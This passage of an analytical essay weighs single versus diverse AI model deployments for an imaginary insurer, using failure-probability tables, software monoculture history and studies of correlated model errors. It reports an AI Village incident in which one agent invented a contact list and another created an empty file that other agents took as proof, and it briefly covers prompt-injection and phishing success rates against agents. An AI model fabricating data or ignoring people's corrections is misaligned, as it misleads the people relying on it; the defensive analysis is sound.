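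The best reply is that both problems depend on how the organisation connects its systems. Birman and Schneider themselves recommend giving each program only the access it needs. The insurer could keep the claims agent out of the software team's files and treat any estimate it sends to accounts as unverified. It could also require two models to agree before releasing a payment, so an attacker would have to fool both.

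Separation doesn't help with every attack. In the 2004 debate, Charney said attackers would either learn to attack two kinds of operating system or not need to attack both. The Slammer worm caused severe disruption after infecting less than 0.2% of internet machines. Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* agrees with Geer that monoculture is dangerous and with Charney that its critics have no compelling remedy. An author's comment under the post adds that some variety might leave the internet more vulnerable to attacks that flood it with traffic, but would probably help a little against attacks that wipe disks. At the insurer, a compromised claims agent might similarly overload a shared gateway and stop all four departments without entering their systems.

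Different systems also have to work together. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, if one supplier's update removes a feature that another product depends on, the combination fails and nobody knows who should fix it. Many experienced IT managers insist on a monoculture for this reason. The column also says that variety improves reliability only if the organisation can keep working when one part fails, the parts fail independently, and their designs are fundamentally different. These conditions are hard for a spare system to meet. But the insurer can limit the damage from a claims failure without a spare, provided its other departments don't depend on claims.

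### Four systems with less attention each

Suppose the insurer's security staff can keep one system's risk at 5% a year, but each system's risk rises to 8% when they divide their time among four. The chance that all four avoid a compromise is 0.92⁴, or 71.6%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 28.4%. The expected loss is 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 workflows a year, compared with 0.6 for the single system. The last row of the table adds the 2% common cause from the earlier example and keeps each system's total risk at 8%.

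| Arrangement | At least one compromise | All twelve workflows lost | Expected workflows lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system at 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Four independent systems at 5% | 18.5% | 0.000625% | 0.6 |
| Four independent systems at 8% | 28.4% | 0.004% | 0.96 |
| Four systems at 8%, with a 2% common cause | 23.9% | 2.0% | 0.96 |

Splitting increases the insurer's average loss of work by 60%. But that average doesn't show whether the company would survive its worst year. Even if the separate systems are neglected and share a common cause of failure, splitting reduces the chance of losing everything in a given year from one in twenty to one in fifty.

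Let *L* be the cost of losing one workflow. As before, *F* is the fixed cost of any year with a compromise, and *K* is the additional cost of losing all twelve workflows. Compared with one system, the arrangement in the last row adds 0.36*L* and about 0.189*F* to the expected yearly cost and saves about 0.03*K*, so splitting is worthwhile if *K* is more than about 12*L* + 6.3*F*. When every system's risk stayed at 5%, *K* had to exceed only 2.8*F*.

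The rise from 5% to 8% is invented, and the real increase could be much smaller. The insurer's staff can't fix flaws inside a rented model, so having more time wouldn't reduce that part of the risk. They could also reuse permission rules and tests across the four systems. But if overstretched staff neglected a shared gateway, the common cause of failure would become more likely. If its probability reached 5%, splitting would no longer make total loss less likely.

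### Putting everything on the strongest model

So far we have assumed that every model is equally risky, but some may resist attacks much better than others. For example, four models might have yearly risks of 2%, 6%, 6% and 10%. If the insurer puts all twelve workflows on the strongest model, it can expect to lose 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 workflows a year. If it gives three workflows to each model, the average risk is 6% and the expected loss is 12 × 0.06 = 0.72, three times as much.

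How well splitting protects against total loss depends on whether the same attacks defeat all four models. If the models fail independently, the chance of losing everything is 0.02 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.00072%. But an attack good enough to defeat the strongest model might defeat the weaker ones too. If it always did, the chance of total loss would be 2% with either one model or four, and splitting would have tripled the insurer's expected loss without making total loss less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that apparently independent models may share vulnerabilities.

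The insurer also has to know which model is strongest for its own work. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) found that security depends on how a model interacts with the software around it, so an organisation can't choose the safest model and the safest design separately. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), one phishing attack succeeded in 11% of runs against a single agent using GPT-5.4, but in 69% when several agents using the same model divided the task. A ranking based on single agents could mislead a company that runs teams of them. The result also favours simpler systems, though it concerns the number of agents, not the variety of models.

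Even with a reliable ranking, the insurer might still want a second model. Suppose it keeps half its workflows on the model with a 2% risk and moves the other half to one with a 3% risk. Its expected loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.30 workflows a year. If the two models fail independently, its chance of losing every workflow falls from 2% to 0.06%.

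## The case for sharing some layers and separating others

An organisation can accept most of the argument for one shared system and still want a second model in a few places. Shared permissions and logs help because one team can set them up well and one investigator can read them. But a model that reviews another model's work is of little use unless the two differ. People who favour a mixture therefore decide layer by layer, and add a separate system only where they can name the failure it would prevent.

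### Why the number of suppliers is a poor measure

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen made a similar argument in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. The study distinguishes two ways AI losses can spread, as Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Concentration risk arises when organisations rely on a common provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Correlated systems can fail together without any outage, and people may notice only when complaints and lawsuits pile up at different companies.

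At the insurer, a cloud outage that stops both claims and customer service would be an example of concentration, while two developers' models accepting the same style of forged repair invoice would be an example of correlation. A second supplier might protect the insurer from the outage but not from the forged invoices. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the study's central finding is that resilience depends on how independent the systems are, not simply on how many an organisation uses.

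The evidence behind this is thin. The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich's own executives and 14 outside specialists. Business Quarter notes that they did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study sorts risks into four zones, from limited losses with clear causes to systemic ones whose scale hardly anyone could estimate in advance. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that this scheme is conceptual and gives no failure probabilities. The study is therefore more useful as a guide to what an organisation should check than as evidence that correlated failures are common.

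### When agreement is misleading

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research group Gradient Institute, describes why correlated errors are so hard to notice from inside an organisation. If several agents share a blind spot, they all give the same wrong answer with confidence, and "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

A manager who judged reviewers by how often they agreed with the claims model would choose a copy of that model over an independent reviewer, because the independent reviewer disagrees each time it stops a false invoice. The copy would rarely disagree, but it can't catch the errors it shares with the claims model.

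Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or unfamiliar cases. It is reasonable to investigate such agreement, but good models also agree on easy cases, so the rate of agreement alone can't show whether a check works.

Models from different developers can also lead each other into the same mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an incident in the AI Village. In this public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took this as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though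 people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

A reviewer that reads the first model's conclusion before forming its own could repeat that model's mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest initially hiding agents' answers from each other. The insurer's second model should therefore reach its own verdict from the original invoice before it sees the claims model's decision.

### Building the arrangement

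The first job is to draw up a map of dependencies. The Zurich study advises companies to look beyond their direct suppliers, and Netzwoche explains that this includes the other providers, models and data sources on which those suppliers rely. For the insurer, the map might look like this:

| Department | Direct supplier | Base model | Cloud | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Chatbot company | Model A | Cloud 1 | Shared |
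| Claims | Claims-software company | Model A | Cloud 2 | Shared |
| Software | Coding-tool company | Model B | Cloud 1 | Shared |
| Finance and legal | Office-software company | Model A | Cloud 2 | None |

The insurer has four suppliers, but a flaw in Model A or a break-in at the gateway would affect nine of its twelve workflows. Reid and colleagues would add columns for further training data and prompting style, since agents can also inherit shared weaknesses from these.

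A map like this shows concentration but very little correlation, because customers rarely know what a developer's training data contained. To test for correlation, the insurer could give both models the same 200 false invoices. If each model misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should have only about two misses in common. If they have 12 in common, the second model catches only 8 of the 20 invoices the first one missed, and the insurer should expect much less from it as a reviewer. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar test for human overseers, in which an organisation adds known errors to the review queue and counts how many the reviewers catch.

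Next, the insurer gives all its agents a common system for identity, permissions and logging. The system issues each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner, and only the access its task requires. Reid and colleagues advise against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. They also want the system to check authority again at every privileged action. Otherwise an agent that can't make payments could ask one that can, and the second agent might treat the request as legitimate. A common log matters because a claim may pass through several agents, none of which holds the whole history. The study of American hospital groups gives some support to this part of the design, since it linked a shared data platform to fewer breaches among groups with varied systems.

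Independent checks are worth adding when an action has serious consequences. Business Quarter usefully distinguishes systems that produce information for someone to review from those that can start transactions or change records. For the most serious actions, a model from a second family reads the source documents and holds the action if it reaches a different conclusion. Testing is needed to show how much more a different model catches than a copy would, and Gradient Institute also recommends human review and rule-based checks. An ordinary program can block a payment that exceeds the policy limit or goes to a bank account added yesterday, and it shares no training data with any model.

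People then review what the models and rules can't settle. If the insurer makes 400 large payments a day and its two models disagree about 5% of them, staff have 20 to review instead of 400. They will miss errors that both models accept, so they should also check a random sample of the rest. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it, because tired reviewers start approving by reflex.

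Work that cannot stop needs a tested fallback. This might be the second model family or staff with a paper form, and the Zurich study recommends testing both kinds, along with the ability to override AI decisions. A second model takes continuing effort to keep ready, so few workflows will justify one. The insurer can use the same second family as both reviewer and spare, but if the main model goes down, the spare does the work with no independent check. Until the main model returns, the insurer could lower the largest sum an agent may approve without a person.

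Everything else stays on the main model. If it summarises a phone call badly, an employee can listen to the recording. A second supplier would add another contract and another set of tests for little benefit.

### Treatments for the twelve workflows

The table rates how dangerous a workflow is when it is wrong separately from how hard it is to do without, because a workflow can be high on one and low on the other. The levels are judgements about an imaginary company, and a real insurer might set them differently.

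| Workflow | Harm if wrong | Can stop for | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer emails | Medium | Hours | Main model with no power to promise payment; second family as tested fallback |
| Summarise phone calls | Low | Weeks | Main model only |
| Translate letters | Low | Days | Main model only |
| Read claim forms | Medium | One day | Main model; rules check policy numbers and dates; second family as tested fallback |
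| Estimate repair costs | High | Days | Main model; second family reviews estimates above a set sum |
| Flag suspected fraud | High | Days | Each family picks cases separately; a person decides |
| Write code | Medium | Days | Main model; no code goes live without review |
| Review code | High | Days | Second family, because the main model wrote the code |
| Look for security holes | High | Weeks | Both families; staff examine whatever either one finds |
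| Draft contracts | High | Days | Main model; a lawyer reads every contract |
| Search company records | Medium | Days | Main model with read-only access to files the employee may already open |
| Prepare monthly accounts | High | Until month-end | Main model; rules reconcile the totals; an accountant signs |

The second family appears in six of the twelve workflows. Contracts and accounts don't use it, despite their high stakes, because a professional already reads every one. A second model would also do little for the record search, where the main danger is that an employee or an attacker sees files they shouldn't, which narrower access addresses directly.

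The insurer also combines the two model families' outputs differently depending on the task. Staff investigate a security hole if either model reports it, because a false alarm wastes only their time. A large repair payment goes out only if both models accept the estimate, because a wrong payment is hard to recover. If the insurer reversed these rules, fooling one model could be enough to release a payment, and staff would not investigate a security hole that only one model reported.

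These ratings will go out of date. Cueto reports Zurich's view that risks can move between zones as adoption and controls change, and the same is true of a single workflow. Call summaries are low-stakes until someone feeds them to the fraud model. A caller can then plant words that influence a fraud decision. The insurer should rate a workflow again whenever it gains a new tool or another system starts using its output.

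### Objections to the mixture

The most serious objection is that the common control layer becomes a single point of failure. Someone who takes over the permission system could grant any agent access to anything, and someone who controls the logs could hide the evidence. Attackers also target gateways, and LiteLLM, a widely used one, has been compromised. If the insurer's control layer has a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that reaches all twelve workflows, the yearly chance of losing all twelve is at least 1%, whichever models the insurer uses.

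Giving each department its own control layer would remove that risk, but the same staff would have to manage four sets of permissions and logs. It is better to limit what each part of the common layer can do. For example, the gateway can be allowed to add log entries but not change existing ones, credentials can expire quickly, and the fallback can reach its model without passing through the gateway.

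In the earlier example, a 2% common cause left about a 2.1% yearly chance of losing both the main model and the spare. If the gateway accounted for half of that common cause and the spare bypassed it by using the separate route, the chance would fall to just over 1%. The insurer gets this protection for emails and claim forms by preparing two workflows instead of twelve. However, an attacker could deliberately cause an outage to push work onto the emergency route, so that route needs the same permission checks and logging as the normal one.

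Critics can also argue that the mixture has the drawbacks of both approaches. The insurer pays for, approves and monitors a second supplier, but still depends on one control layer. The second supplier also sees customers' claims, which gives a thief another place to steal them from.

The design limits these drawbacks but doesn't remove them. The reviewing model needs no tools and no power to pay anyone, so an attacker who fools it can block a good payment or let a bad one through, but can't create one. It also needs to review only large claims. The fixed costs of a second supplier are harder to avoid, and are harder for a small company to bear. Such a company might do better with one model, firm rules and a person who approves large payments.

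A partly implemented mix may be worse than either alternative. An insurer could sign the second contract but never rehearse the fallback or measure whether its reviewer catches anything. It would then pay for two suppliers while its claims department still stopped whenever the main model did. This risk seems serious, given how long companies take to swap models and how few executives told IBM they had an excellent understanding of their dependencies.

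## What software monocultures have shown

Most of the probabilities used so far are invented. Ordinary software offers some real figures, because companies have run identical programs on millions of machines for decades, and researchers have counted how often different programs fail together. Systems may fail together because an attacker exploits a flaw they share, a supplier sends them all the same faulty update, or programmers working separately make the same mistake. Using different software protects well against a supplier's faulty update, but much less reliably against mistakes that many programmers tend to make.

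### Slammer and Log4Shell

Early on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database or a smaller version of it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), they reported that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the worm soon clogged the networks it was using and slowed itself down.

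The Slammer worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply from the victim, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The copies flooded networks and stopped some Bank of America cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle from working, though the worm did not steal or delete anything. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached nearly every machine it could infect.

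The victims shared both the flaw and a failure to install the patch, which Microsoft had released before the flaw became public. The vulnerable software was also far less common than Windows. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm this fast could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. Rarity had given software some protection because worms that searched at random seldom found it, but Slammer showed that this protection was weak.

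Very different products can also share a flaw because they share a component. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got a vulnerable program to log a certain line of text, Log4j could fetch and run the attacker's code. A company that bought its programs from five suppliers could still have had Log4j in all of them. The attack resembles prompt injection, because in both cases a system follows instructions in text that it should only record or read.

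### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's software watches companies' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update containing new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules belonged to a type with 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to check against them. Earlier rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the program never looked for a 21st value. One of the new rules required that value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

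CrowdStrike's automatic checker should have stopped the faulty rule, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the rule. The tests had missed the mismatch too, because they used wildcards in the same field. These checks were not independent, because they shared the assumption that caused the fault.

The CrowdStrike update that caused the outage was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributed the broad effects to the use of CrowdStrike by many companies that run critical services. The outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, the US government's audit office noted in *Cyber Resiliency*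 (2024).

The 50% cap proposed in the 2003 report against Windows would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. The cap applied to operating systems, while the faulty program ran inside one, and only a tiny share of machines had the program. The harm to each company depended on how many of its own essential computers ran CrowdStrike's software.

Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance covered 10% to 20% of the loss. The figure includes only lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion. The average loss per company was $44 million, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines,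 according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). That $44 million average presumably covers only the companies the outage hit, since $5.4 billion divided among some 500 companies is about $11 million each.

Recovery was slow because withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to restart them in safe mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Many disks were encrypted, and some organisations could not get the recovery keys because of the outage, as TechTarget reported in *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, but staff might still have to enter a recovery key for each machine. The number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, ten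 days after the update.

The insurer could easily make the same mistake with its fallback. If it stores the spare model's passwords in a system that runs through the main gateway, staff may be unable to reach them when the gateway fails.

A mix of operating systems would have helped here. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. CrowdStrike has since adopted a cheaper remedy, staged releases, which Raghavan and Schneier had recommended, and it now lets customers choose when and where to install new rules. Staging can catch a fault that crashes machines immediately, but it may miss one that takes weeks to appear.

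### Flaws that different operating systems share

In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used a US government catalogue of security flaws to study how often different operating systems have the same weaknesses. They looked at 11 server operating systems from 1994 to 2011. After removing vague, disputed and duplicate entries, they had 2,270 flaws.

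The table gives some of their counts. The last column includes only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a physically secure server with no extra applications installed.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared on isolated servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat, both Linux | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
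| OpenBSD and FreeBSD, both BSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2000 | 444 and 495 | 2 | 1 |

Operating systems with common ancestors shared many flaws. Of the flaws in Windows Server 2008, 84% were also in Windows Server 2003, whereas Red Hat and Windows 2000 had only two in common. A buyer who wants variety should therefore ask where the code came from, because products with different names may share much of it. The last column also suggests that removing unneeded applications and remote access can reduce the overlap in flaws, even between closely related systems.

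However, the same figures support the critics' point that variety gives attackers more ways in. Red Hat had 444 flaws and Windows 2000 had 495, so a company running both was exposed to 937 different flaws over the period. Almost none of them would have let an attacker directly into both systems, but any of them might have let an attacker into one. The company would therefore still have had to keep the two well separated.

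Seven flaws affected four or more systems even on isolated servers. One of them, a weakness in the handling of internet connections, affected six. Another, from 2008, let attackers send people to false internet addresses, and the catalogue listed it for three versions of Linux and two of Windows. This weakness was in a protocol followed by both BIND, a widely used address server, and Windows' own address server, although Garcia and colleagues attributed it to BIND. Separately written programs can therefore share a flaw because they implement the same standard. Garcia and colleagues also cite an analysis by Rajnovic, which found that 21% of 2,356 American vulnerability notices from 2000 to 2010 involved more than one supplier.

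Garcia and colleagues did not consider their results definitive. A catalogue entry may list a system that nobody has tested for the flaw, or leave out one that has it. Researchers also look harder at popular systems, so a rare system may appear to have fewer flaws than it does. A shared flaw sometimes needs a different attack on each system, in which case counting shared flaws would overstate the danger.

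### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers have tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and using the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, attracted interest again in 2026 because language models reduce the cost of writing extra versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. It works best if the versions fail independently, and in the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do.

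In an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one carefully tested specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

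Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, almost ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The two groups of students also made some of the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed 71 times, and two programs from California failed on all 71 of those tests. Checking the Virginia program against either of those two would have caught none of its failures.

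Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

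The experiment's published counts can be used to calculate how much a second or third program would have helped, though people often remember the experiment as showing that variety doesn't work. The table treats a majority vote of three programs as wrong whenever at least two of them failed.

| Arrangement, averaged over all possible choices | Failures per million tests if independent | Actual failures per million tests |
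|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, majority wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

Two randomly chosen programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. But a single program failed about 54 times as often as two failed together. Majority voting among three programs still cut failures by a factor of 19, though someone who assumed independence would have expected a much larger reduction.

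One bad program accounts for about half of all the failures, which makes the single-program average look worse. Six programs never failed, so a buyer who could have identified one of them would not have needed a vote. The 200 acceptance tests could not single them out, because all 27 programs passed. The insurer has the same difficulty telling which model is strongest.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other programs. Most of their programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

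### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already worked out why this might happen. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. An input's difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen program will get it wrong.

Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims and wants two models to decide whether the policy covers each one. In 9,000 of them the answer is clear, and both models get it right. The other 1,000 depend on an ambiguous clause, and each model gets 500 of those wrong, an overall error rate of 5%.

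Every mistake falls among the 1,000 ambiguous claims. Each model is wrong on half of these, so both are wrong on a quarter, or 250 claims. If the mistakes were independent across all 10,000 claims, both models would be wrong on 5% of 5%, or 25 claims. The actual overlap is ten times as large, even though neither model copied the other and their answers on any given ambiguous claim are independent.

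In general, the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. In the example, average difficulty is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0225, so the chance of a joint failure is 0.05² + 0.0225, or 2.5%. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought that was unlikely in most applications.

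Adding more models may not help much with the ambiguous claims. If three models vote on these claims and each is wrong half the time, the majority is also wrong half the time. If each were wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. The insurer would do better to send every disagreement to a person, though in the original example this would still miss the 250 claims that both models get wrong.

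In one invented but plausible case, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 programs to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

An attacker who chooses the models' inputs can make them fail together more often. Someone who sends the insurer only ambiguous claims would fool both models on one claim in four, compared with one in forty for ordinary claims. Tests on typical cases can therefore greatly overstate how much a second model would protect against an attack.

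However, the formula gives an average over randomly chosen programs, and a particular pair may do better. Two programs that fail on completely different inputs never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Running the earlier false-invoice test on several models could help the insurer find such a pair.

### How AI models differ from ordinary software

The explanation based on difficulty probably applies to AI models too, because it requires only that some inputs are harder than others for most of the systems in use, however those systems work. Failures may overlap even more among models from different developers than among the students' programs, since the developers train their models on much of the same text.

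Models also make mistakes much more often than those programs did, which makes their shared mistakes easier to measure. The insurer might learn a lot from a few hundred difficult claims, whereas Knight and Leveson needed a million tests. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. The insurer can measure how often two models both approve a false invoice, but it can't use tests to become confident that a once-in-a-century failure won't hit both.

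Ordinary programs usually respond to the same input in the same way, so an attack that works on one copy will generally work on other copies with the same settings. A model's answers, however, vary from run to run. If a hidden instruction succeeds 30% of the time and an attacker sends it once to an agent in each of the insurer's twelve workflows, it would succeed in 3.6 of them on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all twelve. But this variation helps only if someone notices the failed attempts and stops the attack. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts on each agent without being noticed has about a 71% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

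Flaws in models are also harder to fix. CrowdStrike's engineers found the missing value, supplied it and added a check, after which the company could say that the same failure would not recur. No single line of code makes a model tend to obey hidden instructions. Its developer can train it to resist known examples, but other wordings may still work, and the training may change its other behavior. A weakness in a shared model could therefore last much longer than one in a shared program, which strengthens the case for putting limits around the model.

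Some lessons of Slammer and CrowdStrike reverse for hosted models, which run on computers the supplier controls. Slammer spread because thousands of owners had not installed a patch, but the developer of a hosted model can update it for all customers at once. A bad update reaches them just as fast, and the insurer can try a new version on one workflow first only if the supplier keeps the old one available.

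Reversing a bad model update should be easier than recovery was for CrowdStrike's customers, because nobody has to visit millions of crashed machines. Noticing the problem may be harder. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious within minutes, while an insurer's model that starts approving slightly too many claims keeps producing plausible answers. By the time anyone notices, the insurer may have thousands of decisions to review, and restoring the old model won't correct them.

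Slammer was also unusually easy to block. Its traffic went to a network port that few important services used, so administrators could shut it with little disruption. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a port used for ordinary web traffic might have done more harm than the worm. A malicious instruction emailed to the insurer looks much more like the web traffic case, because it arrives through the same channel as genuine claims and can be worded in countless ways.

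### Missing comparisons

These cases don't show whether organisations that diversified suffered less harm overall. Garcia and colleagues counted flaws rather than break-ins, and Knight and Leveson tested programs on random inputs, without an attacker. A company that runs several systems may also be larger, richer or better staffed than one that runs a single system, so comparing their losses could be misleading. The public record is also uneven. An outage that stops a whole airline makes the news, but few people hear about an airline that avoided one because it had a second system, or about the small failures that the second system caused.

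The CrowdStrike outage was close to a natural experiment, because some machines were immune for reasons unrelated to how well their owners managed them. A useful study would compare similar airlines that ran different shares of their check-in and crew-scheduling computers on Windows, and would include what each had spent on running more than one operating system. The published breakdowns of Parametrix's estimate compare industries, so they can't show whether an airline with a mix of systems lost less.

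## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have given the same questions to hundreds of AI models and recorded which each model got wrong. Some studies found that models from different developers share far more mistakes than chance would produce, while another found almost no questions that every model got wrong. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

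### Three measures of shared mistakes

Suppose the insurer has several models sort claims into four categories, so each claim has one right answer and three wrong ones.

Agreement when both are wrong is the percentage of claims misclassified by both models for which they choose the same wrong category. Models that give the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, while different wrong answers at least reveal a problem. If the only options are to approve or reject, two wrong models always agree, so the measure is always 100% and therefore useless.

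Pairwise error correlation measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same claims, even if their wrong answers differ. It is 0 if the models' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same claims. If both models have error rate *p* and their error correlation is *r*, they are both wrong on a fraction *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) of the claims.

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. With two models, the formula above gives it exactly. With three or more, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate it, as two invented groups of three models show. In both groups, each model is wrong on 20 of 100 claims and any two models are both wrong on 10, so every pairwise correlation is 0.375.

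| Claims out of 100 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 60 | 70 |
| One model wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two models wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |

The pairs in Group A all share the same ten mistakes, while each pair in Group B shares a different ten. If the insurer always knew which model to trust, it could get every claim right with Group B but only 90 with Group A.

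A majority vote reverses the ranking of the two groups. If models that are wrong together choose the same category, the vote is wrong on 10 claims in Group A and 30 in Group B. Those 30 errors are more than any one of the models would make alone. A low all-wrong rate therefore helps only someone who can tell which model is right.

### Why wrong models so often agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford University's Helm and one run by the AI platform Hugging Face. The agreement expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers instead of four.

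| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, it was also higher between models with the same architecture.

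More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues independently found the same pattern. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, an average pair from different developers would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points on Helm, but nearly seven on Hugging Face. An insurer that buys the two best models from two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

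Models with unrelated product names can also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The 33% baseline probably makes the Helm result look more alarming than it is, because it assumes that models choose each wrong answer equally often. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose the most plausible one 70% of the time and the other two 20% and 10% of the time. Two models choosing independently would still give the same answer in 54% of the cases where both were wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions themselves.

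Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the model it marks answers 60 correctly, and both get the judge's 20 missed questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the judge will mark those 12 as correct and give the model a score of 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. The insurer should therefore not let its main model choose its own reviewer.

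Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because 20 excellent recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people.

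The models in this study are now old; they include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which came out in 2024. If more accurate models still make more similar mistakes, two current models may agree even more often when both are wrong. But current models also make far fewer mistakes on exam questions like these, so they may share fewer in total.

### A shared blind spot that turned out to be a grading error

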